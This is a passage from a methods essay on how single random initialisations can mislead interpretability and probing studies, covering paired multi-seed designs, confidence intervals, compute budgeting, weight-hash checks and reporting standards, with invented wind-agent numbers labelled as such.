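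A single random draw can also mislead within one network. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that language models use to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". To show that the chosen heads matter, Xu removed them and compared the damage with that from removing randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The intact one-billion-parameter Pythia model got 4.05% of the test items right. In one version of the random control, removing heads unexpectedly raised this to 36.05%. Xu repeated the control with eight more seeds and got an average of 8.02%, with values from 0.65% to 28.30%, all below the original result.

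The seed in that control determines which heads to remove but doesn't change the weights, so it contributes to the measurement noise $\varepsilon$. For another model, OLMo 1B, the original draw was in the middle of a narrow range. The researcher can't tell from one draw which of these situations applies.

Xu also trained a model of 51 million parameters six times with different seeds. All six models learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in a text, but the search for the responsible heads gave a different set each time. In the first run it picked four heads in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15. In the other five it picked heads in the last three of the eight layers. Removing the heads picked in one of those five runs had no effect on the first model. The four first-layer heads also mattered in that other run's model, where removing them cut accuracy from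 0.53 to 0.25. Still, anyone who had trained only the first model would have concluded that the skill is located in the first layer.

In other cases the seeds hardly matter. Jeon and colleagues found one large loss from pretraining, −0.290 ± 0.035, that would have appeared with any of their five seeds. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example. The researchers predicted people's brain responses to photographs from the activations of image networks. They scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how fully it recovered the part of the response that repeats when the person sees the same photograph again. Pretrained networks beat randomly initialised ones by 0.177, while the standard deviation over four random seeds was 0.027. The gap is more than six times the standard deviation, so one random initialisation per architecture would almost certainly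 have given the right sign. The size would have been somewhat off, since the comparisons that use a single seed put the gap at 0.214.

The four seeds vary only the untrained networks, however. Each of the four architectures has one pretrained checkpoint, and the 95% interval around the gap, 0.162 to 0.192, comes from resampling combinations of person, hemisphere and brain region. The interval describes how far the result would carry over to other brains, but not how much the gap would change with a second pretraining run. Nakamura and colleagues are careful not to treat response directions, data folds and networks as independent samples.

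These cases suggest that a gap over the control several times the spread between untrained draws is unlikely to disappear with a different seed, while a gap of a few points could, though I wouldn't treat this as a general rule.

### The case for studying one network

Many good interpretability studies examine a single network in depth, and their defenders have two sound arguments.

An existence claim needs only one case. If people doubt that some kind of recurrent agent can keep a hidden wind in memory, one agent that demonstrably does so settles the question, however rare such agents are. The lower limit of 0.05 for one initialisation does not undermine the claim, which is about possibility rather than frequency. The evidence about that one agent still has to be solid. If the probe had only recovered the agent's position, the claim would fail for reasons unrelated to sample size.

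The other argument is that a deployed model may itself be the object of study. A company that has released a language model to millions of people wants to know what that model represents, not what networks trained from other seeds might represent. The relevant sample is the range of inputs the model will receive. Retraining the largest models is infeasible anyway, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge.

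A finding about one checkpoint may not hold after the developer retrains the model with a different seed. Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model therefore has to check the probe again on every new version instead of relying on the earlier study.

Neither argument applies to general claims about causes, such as "training in wind teaches agents to track it", because these are neither existence claims nor descriptions of one released agent.

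### A test case: planning in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent without an explicit model of its world can learn to plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The main analysis uses one agent, a network with three recurrent layers that makes three internal passes before each move. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

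For every square, Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect probe. In the second layer, the probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four box directions. The same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

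Across five training seeds for each probe, the F1 scores for the directions in that layer varied by 0.0005 or less. This shows that the probe-fitting procedure is stable, but all the probes were trained on the same agent.

The raw-board baseline tests whether the probe could have worked out the plan by itself. It is a weaker check than an untrained control, because a random network of this kind mixes information from neighbouring squares before the probe reads it. The baseline rises to about 0.4 when the probe sees a three-by-three patch of squares, compared with 0.93 or more for the agent's activations. The study also probed checkpoints from the first 50 million of 250 million training steps and found that the scores rose early. But the labels for each checkpoint came from its own episodes, so part of the rise may be due to the agent's play becoming more predictable.

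The interventions test whether the agent uses the directions that the probes found, which a probe alone can't show. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's own weight vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as planned. Depending on the layer, the agent itself took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, against 28% to 34% with random vectors of similar size. In the levels that tested box pushing, it pushed the box the long way round in 56% to 81%, against 4% to 32% with random vectors. So the agent does use these directions, which is strong support for the claim that such an agent can plan. The 200 levels of each type are 25 designs in eight orientations, so it matters whether the unit is the level or the design.

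Everything in that chain concerns one agent. The study also examined two recurrent agents with other numbers of layers and passes, and a convolutional agent without memory. Plans could be decoded from all three, and their behaviour could be steered to some extent. This extends the existence claim to other architectures, but there is only one trained agent of each design. If we generously count the four as independent draws from some population of Sokoban players, the lower limit is $0.05^{1/4}$, or 0.47.

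The main agent carried both kinds of plan in all three layers, but the nine-layer agent carried box plans reliably only in layers 6 to 8, and steering it required vectors four times as large. Because these agents differ in architecture as well as initial weights, comparing them can't show how much a new seed alone would change. Until someone retrains the main agent from a new seed, the layer, the exact direction in the activations and the style of search, which resembled working forward from boxes and backward from targets at once, should be treated as facts about that agent. Bush and colleagues mostly avoid generalising beyond this. They present the result as evidence that agents can learn to plan, and leave the influence of architecture and environment to future work. A claim that Sokoban's irreversible moves cause planning would need a null agent and several initialisations.

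### What a single-initialisation study may write

The wind experiment can be reported with the same restraint. The left-hand sentences below fairly report results from one $\theta_0$ with an untrained control and a null agent, while the right-hand ones overstate those results.

| Supported by one initialisation | Not supported by one initialisation |
|---|---|
| "A linear probe reads the wind from this agent's memory with 83% accuracy on held-out episodes." | "Agents trained in wind represent its direction." |
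| "From this $\theta_0$, the wind agent scored 22 points above its null agent." | "Training in wind raises decodability by 22 points." |
| "A recurrent agent of this size can learn to keep the wind in memory." | "Recurrent agents tend to keep the wind in memory." |
| "Accuracy varied by two points over 100 probe fits." | "The effect is robust, with a standard deviation of two points." |
| "The wind was most decodable from the second layer of this network." | "Agents store the wind in the second layer." |

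Papers that overgeneralise from one initialisation mostly do so through plural nouns and the general present tense, which are easy to slip into when writing an abstract. A sentence like this in the methods section prevents much of the confusion: "All agents started from one saved set of random weights, and error bars show the spread over probe fits, not over initialisations."

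## Repeating the comparison over several initialisations

A researcher can extend a result beyond a single $\theta_0$ by drawing more initialisations and repeating the whole comparison from each. In the crossed version of the wind experiment, every initialisation produces two agents, one trained in the windy grid and one, the null agent, trained in still air. The wind agent's probe score minus the null agent's is one data point. Running thousands of episodes and fitting dozens of probes can make that difference more precise, but it does not add data points.

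### Five pairs of agents

Suppose the researcher draws five sets of random weights, saves each to a file, and trains both agents from each file. All ten agents and the five untrained networks process the same neutral-walker recordings, and the researcher averages each network's score over many probe fits. The scores below are invented, and the first row repeats those used earlier to split up a probe result.

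| Initialisation | Untrained | Null agent | Wind agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The gaps have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.095. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gap is

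$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} = 0.10 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.095}{\sqrt 5},$$

or about −0.02 to 0.22. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. For three initialisations it would be 4.303, and for ten 2.262.

The first initialisation alone would have given 0.22, about twice the mean. The five together are compatible with an average effect of zero and with one as large as 0.22. Ten initialisations with the same mean and spread would give an interval from about 0.03 to 0.17. If the true mean and spread were 0.10 and 0.095, an experiment with five initialisations would produce an interval that excludes zero a little over 40% of the time, and one with ten would do so about 85% of the time.

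The interval describes the average gap and narrows towards a point with more initialisations, but the spread of individual gaps doesn't shrink. The same five values give a 95% prediction interval of about −0.19 to 0.39 for the gap at a sixth initialisation. Readers who want to predict the gap for a pair they train themselves need the prediction interval, or at least the list of gaps.

Both intervals assume that gaps follow a roughly normal distribution, and five values are too few to check this. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent, DQN, many times on a small navigation task, and about one run in twenty failed badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no such failure, in which case the researcher overestimates the average return and underestimates the spread. They conclude that five runs are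 almost never enough for strong claims and that even thirty can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed. They measured returns, not probe gaps, but a rare initialisation on which windy training wrecks the memory would be easy to miss for the same reason.

A sign-flip test does not assume normality, but it is still limited by the shortage of data. If the wind made no difference, each gap would be as likely to have the opposite sign, so the test compares the observed mean with the means under all $2^n$ ways of assigning signs. Five gaps give 32 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The test therefore needs at least six initialisations to reach the usual 0.05, even if every gap is large and positive. For the gaps in the table, the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125.

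### What pairing gains

The alternative to the crossed design is to train the wind agents from five initialisations and the null agents from five others. To compare the two designs, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a probe score across initialisations, the same for both kinds of agent, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores that share a $\theta_0$. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so one gap has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2$, and the mean of $n$ gaps has variance

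$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With separate initialisations, $\rho$ is zero and the variance is $2\sigma^2/n$. In the table, the scores of each kind of agent have a standard deviation of a little over 0.10, and the correlation between the columns is 0.59. Pairing therefore removes 59% of the variance. Without pairing, the same precision would take about twelve agents of each kind instead of five. Treating the two columns as independent groups would give an interval from −0.05 to 0.25.

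The gain depends entirely on $\rho$, which is roughly the share of a score's variance that the initial weights contribute equally in both environments. Patterson and colleagues name the initial weights and the stream of data each agent experiences as the two main sources of variation between agents that one algorithm produces. A pair of wind agents has the same initial weights but only partly the same data, since the environments differ by design and the agents soon make different moves.

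Small agents trained from scratch may well have a $\rho$ near zero. Kwok and colleagues found that extremely small changes early in training can lead otherwise identical runs to different solutions. If such changes affect probe scores that strongly, two agents with a common $\theta_0$ will score no more alike than two with different initialisations, and subtracting one score from the other will cancel nothing. The same happens when training erases the effect of the initial weights, or when those weights help in wind and hinder in still air. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which examines the question in an economic simulation with many learning agents, adds that a negative correlation makes the paired design less precise than independent runs. The paired analysis is still valid in that case, but inefficient.

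Pairing also has a small drawback, because five gaps leave only four degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, whereas two independent groups of five leave eight. The interval's multiplier is therefore 2.776 instead of 2.306. With five initialisations, pairing shortens the interval only when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.3, and with ten only when it exceeds about 0.14. An estimate of $\rho$ from the same five pairs is too rough to guide the choice of analysis, since a correlation of 0.59 from five pairs has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.97. Probing a few dozen untrained networks is more informative and requires no training. If their scores hardly differ, there is little inherited variation for pairing to remove.

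Using separate random generators, as recommended for the null agent, also raises $\rho$ where possible. This matters most when the two networks differ in size. Patterson and colleagues point out that under a single global seed, building the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two agents start in different places and learn from different data from the first step.

### Two published crossed designs

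Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, ran a paired analysis on a larger scale than most probing studies. They asked whether learning to classify photographs improves a network's sense of number, which earlier work had found even in untrained networks. They tested 20 random initialisations of AlexNet, an image classifier, each one untrained, after training on about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and after the same training with shuffled labels. They showed every network the same 18,000 pictures of black and white dots and fitted linear probes for the number of dots (1 to 30) and the proportion that were white (in seven steps).

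The wind experiment needs their statistical procedure, which treats the initialisation as the unit of replication. They averaged results over data folds and over repeated draws of units within a network, then compared untrained with trained networks in paired t-tests across the 20 initialisations. Counting each fold as a separate case would have produced smaller p-values from the same 20 networks.

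| AlexNet, mean of 20 initialisations | Number of dots | Proportion of white dots |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 69.2% |
| Trained on photographs | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 4.9% | 23.9% |

The study also shows why a crossed design should include the untrained network as well as a null. For the number of dots, the gap is 7.8 points when the untrained score is subtracted and 24.3 points when the shuffled-label score is subtracted. Most of the larger gap reflects the damage that training on shuffled labels did to a representation already present at $\theta_0$. A researcher who reported only that gap would have attributed to training on photographs an ability the network largely had before.

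Cho and colleagues extended the comparison to eleven other architectures, but they used five networks for one of these and a single network for each of the rest. The direction of the effect generalises across these architectures, but only the AlexNet and perhaps the ResNet-50 results provide much evidence about initialisations. They call their summaries descriptive for the part of the study that edited the activations of one checkpoint per architecture.

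In *From Acting to Learning*, Yan, Jie and colleagues (2026) trained 288 models to compare nine rules for choosing which records of past household tasks a language model should train on. They tested each rule on two pools of records, with eight initialisation seeds and two seeds for drawing and ordering the records. This gives 16 models for each rule and pool, but Yan and colleagues count eight initialisations, because two models that share a starting point are not independent cases. They averaged over the two sampling seeds first, used hashes to check that the models in each comparison had the same initial weights, and published the gap for every initialisation.

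The best rule beat random selection at all eight initialisations in both pools. Its advantage ranged from 6.3 to 11.3 percentage points in one pool and from 0.8 to 9.8 in the other. Reporting only the average of 6.0 would have hidden the spread in the second pool.

The models from all eight initialisations started from the same pretrained checkpoint with four billion parameters, and the seed set only a small block of added weights and the random dropping of units during training. By the standard this report uses for pretrained models, the study has eight draws of the added weights and one $\theta_0$ for everything else. The follow-up on 128 new task groups reused the trained models, so it tested whether the advantage holds on other tasks but not whether it holds from other starting points.

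### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose there is enough computing time to train 20 agents. Fitting a probe takes very little time by comparison, so the researcher can fit a hundred per agent and ignore their noise. The researcher must then choose between training from new initialisations and rerunning old ones with fresh seeds for exploration and data order. The figures below use the invented spreads from the discussion of single initialisations, where the gap has a standard deviation of 0.08 between initialisations and 0.04 between reruns from the same $\theta_0$.

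| Initialisations | Pairs trained from each | Standard error of the mean gap | Typical half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.058 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.081 | Not computable |

Using more initialisations gives a narrower interval in every case, and would do so even if the two spreads were swapped. With a spread of 0.02 between initialisations and 0.08 between reruns, the first two rows have almost the same standard error (about 0.026 and 0.027), but ten initialisations still give the narrower interval because they leave more degrees of freedom. Each new initialisation also includes a new rerun, so nothing is lost by choosing it over another rerun of an existing one.

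The balance changes when a new $\theta_0$ is expensive, as it is for a pretrained model. Let $c_\theta$ be the cost of producing a new $\theta_0$ and $c_r$ the cost of training one pair from it, and let $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_r$ be the two spreads. For a fixed total cost, the most precise design trains about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_\theta}{c_r}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_\theta}$$

pairs from each checkpoint. If pretraining costs as much as a hundred fine-tuned pairs, this gives $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. For random weights $c_\theta$ is practically zero and the answer is the minimum, one.

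In the crossed design, each new initialisation gets its own data-order and exploration seeds, which the two agents of a pair share. The spread of the gaps then reflects everything that would differ if somebody else repeated the experiment. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) advises randomising as many sources of variation as possible when the budget is tight. Holding the data order fixed throughout would make the interval look narrower than it should. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* used one data order for all its seeds, and so describes its standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation.

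If the runs differ in both initial weights and data order, nobody can tell which of the two caused a spread in the results. Usually this doesn't matter, because the claim is that the effect appears whatever the seeds. When it does matter, the researcher has to vary the two separately, and their contributions won't add up to the total. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained image generators and measured how much a standard quality score varied between runs. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation, varying only the data order 51%, and varying only the noise added at each training step 77%. If the three sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.50, but the measured value was 0.44, so each source adds less variation to the others than it produces alone.

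*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five weight seeds and three shuffle seeds. Both had about equal influence on how models behaved on inputs unlike their training data, and neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs. A wind probe's scores might therefore be stable across seeds on recordings from the kind of grid the agents trained on, but vary a good deal on recordings where the wind stops halfway, so a pilot study should measure the spread on the recordings that the final claim will use.

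Adding a second null environment, such as one whose wind changes direction at every step, means training three agents per initialisation instead of two. Eighteen agents then cover six initialisations rather than nine, and the half-width grows from about 0.06 to 0.09. The second null is worthwhile if the open question is which feature of the wind matters. If the first gap isn't yet distinguishable from zero, a second null will mostly produce another inconclusive gap, and adding initialisations is more useful. The untrained control needs no training, so it belongs in every row.

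A claim about windy grids in general also needs a sample of grids, because one layout, like one $\theta_0$, is a single draw. The solution that takes the least compute is to give each initialisation its own layout, which the wind and null agents in a pair share. Ten pairs then sample ten initialisations and ten layouts together.

### When a mixed-effects model is worth using

A paired t-test is enough when each initialisation has one pair, or when every initialisation has the same number of reruns and the researcher first averages them into one gap per initialisation. A mixed-effects model estimates fixed quantities, such as the average effect of the wind, together with the variances of random ones, such as the effects of individual initialisations. In these balanced designs, it would normally give the same answer by a more complicated method.

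It becomes useful when the design is untidy or has several layers: some runs crashed and left unequal numbers, there are four environments and not two, or many fine-tuned models descend from each of a few checkpoints. A reasonable model for the wind agents is

$$s_{eir} = \mu + \alpha_e + b_i + g_{ei} + \varepsilon_{eir},$$

where $r$ numbers the reruns. This is the decomposition used for single initialisations, with the initialisation effects $b_i$ and the interactions $g_{ei}$ now treated as random draws whose variances the software estimates.

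Leaving out $g_{ei}$ is a mistake, because the model then assumes that the wind has the same effect from every $\theta_0$ and counts each rerun as independent evidence about that effect. With five initialisations, ten reruns of each and the spreads used above, the standard error of the mean gap should be about 0.036, but without the interaction term the software would report about 0.013. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) meets the same clustering in a public collection of 125 language-model runs, with five fine-tuning seeds for each of 25 pretraining seeds. It keeps one fine-tuning seed and analyses 25 independent runs. The variance per run stayed within 20% of that in the full collection on all three tasks, so little was lost.

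*Memory or a Clock?* uses a fuller model because it evaluates 30 training seeds on a common set of maps. Some maps are harder for every agent, and some are harder only for certain seeds. In such a design, the variance of an average score over $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ repeated evaluations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}.$$

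Adding initialisations shrinks the first, third and last terms, but not the map term. If all wind agents are scored on recordings from three grid layouts, even a thousand initialisations won't show how they would score on a fourth. Taking differences within pairs helps here too, because the difficulty of a layout cancels out when it is the same for both agents. With fewer than about five initialisations, no model can estimate the variances well, and it is more honest to report a table of the raw gaps.

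### Checking that the weights are what the design says

A crossed design makes two promises: the agents of a pair start from identical weights, and different initialisations start from independent ones. Both are easy to break without noticing, and both take minutes to check. Hashing every saved tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's connections) tests the first promise:

```python
import hashlib, torch

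def fingerprint(path):
    weights = torch.load(path, map_location="cpu")
    return {name: hashlib.sha256(w.numpy().tobytes()).hexdigest()
            for name, w in weights.items()}

wind = fingerprint("wind_init3_step0.pt")
null = fingerprint("null_init3_step0.pt")
print([n for n in wind.keys() | null.keys() if wind.get(n) != null.get(n)])
```

An empty list means the two agents have the same tensors with the same values. Hashing each tensor separately is better than hashing the whole file, because files can differ in irrelevant details such as a stored date, and a list of names shows which tensors don't match.

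For the second promise, different hashes are not enough, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The researcher should measure how far apart the weights are. For two tensors $A$ and $B$ drawn independently with mean zero and the same scale, the product $A\cdot B$ is close to zero, so

$$\frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2}}{\lVert A\rVert} \approx \sqrt 2 .$$

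A ratio near 1.41 indicates independent draws, and a ratio near zero indicates copies. Tensors that always start at a fixed value, such as zero, will match across all initialisations and should be left out. In Pythia-160M, 98 of the 148 tensors start this way.

This check would have passed a set of models that all trained from the same initial weights. The PolyPythias collection includes three "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M, which were supposed to keep the original's data order but start from new weights. Tang and colleagues compared the released checkpoints and found that the random tensors differed from the original's at step 0, by the expected ratio of about $\sqrt2$, but matched them exactly at step 1. The learning rate is zero in the first step, so training could not have changed the weights, and something must have reset them to the original's after the first save.

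Tang and colleagues confirmed that the finished models descend from the reset weights by using rows of the embedding matrix that correspond to no token in the training text. These rows receive no gradient, and weight decay only shrinks them by a common factor. In all three models, the final rows pointed in the same direction as at step 1 (cosine similarity above 0.999999997). A similar check is possible for a wind agent if its designer adds one input that is always zero. The weights leading out of that input never receive a gradient, so they can be used to identify the agent's $\theta_0$ after training.

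The weight-seed models aren't exact copies of Pythia-160M either. The optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients, and the evidence indicates that this average still included a first gradient computed at the discarded weights. The models' first real update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, and by the end of training they were about as far from the original as models trained on a different data order. The differences between runs would have looked plausible to anyone who treated the models as new initialisations, which is perhaps why the error lasted. Tang and colleagues also checked three seeds of the versions in which the seed was meant to change both the weights and the data order, and those did have different weights.

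Such an error can affect the conclusions of other studies. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out to compare 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs that differ only in initialisation with runs that differ only in data order, and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more. If the first group is the released weight-seed models, the comparison can't support that conclusion, because those models all start from the same weights.

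*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a long series of experiments run by an autonomous research system, contains the opposite error, equal seeds with unequal weights. One experiment tested whether removing some position-related terms from a language model's attention changed the relative benefit of two kinds of training text, compact restatements and plain repetition. Both architectures used the same seed, but the smaller model drew its random numbers in a different order during construction, so 53 of the 140 tensors that the two had in common started with different values.

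After Yang and colleagues copied the shared tensors from one model to the other, the estimated interaction between architecture and text went from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The apparent interaction had come from the starting weights. The reduced architecture still performed worse overall. Yang and colleagues advise checking the names, shapes and actual starting values of the tensors and copying the common ones explicitly. For wind agents, this matters whenever the two sides of a comparison differ in architecture, for instance when one has an extra output.

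To confirm that both agents start from the same weights, the researcher can load $\theta_0$ from a file into both, save the weights again from inside the training program just before the first update, and hash that second copy to check that it matches $\theta_0$. If the first update has a learning rate of zero, a third copy saved after it should also match.

### What to report

The methods section and its appendix should let a reader recompute the mean gap and judge how far it generalises. For the five-initialisation wind experiment, that takes the following:

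- **The number of initialisations**, separate from the number of trained agents: five initialisations, ten agents. Any initialisation that the researcher dropped belongs here with the reason, as does the fact that several "initialisations" share a pretrained checkpoint.
- **Which seeds varied**, and what each one controlled: initial weights, data order, exploration, the environment's random events, the recorded episodes, and the split for the probe. For each, the report should say whether the two agents of a pair shared it.
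- **Every gap**, in a table or as points on a plot (0.22, 0.05, 0.14, −0.03 and 0.12), next to the mean and its interval, with a statement that the interval covers variation over initialisations.
- **The untrained and null scores for each initialisation**, on the same recordings as the trained scores, along with the position-only baseline.
- **The saved $\theta_0$ files**, or their hashes if the files are too large to publish, from the copy that the training program actually used.
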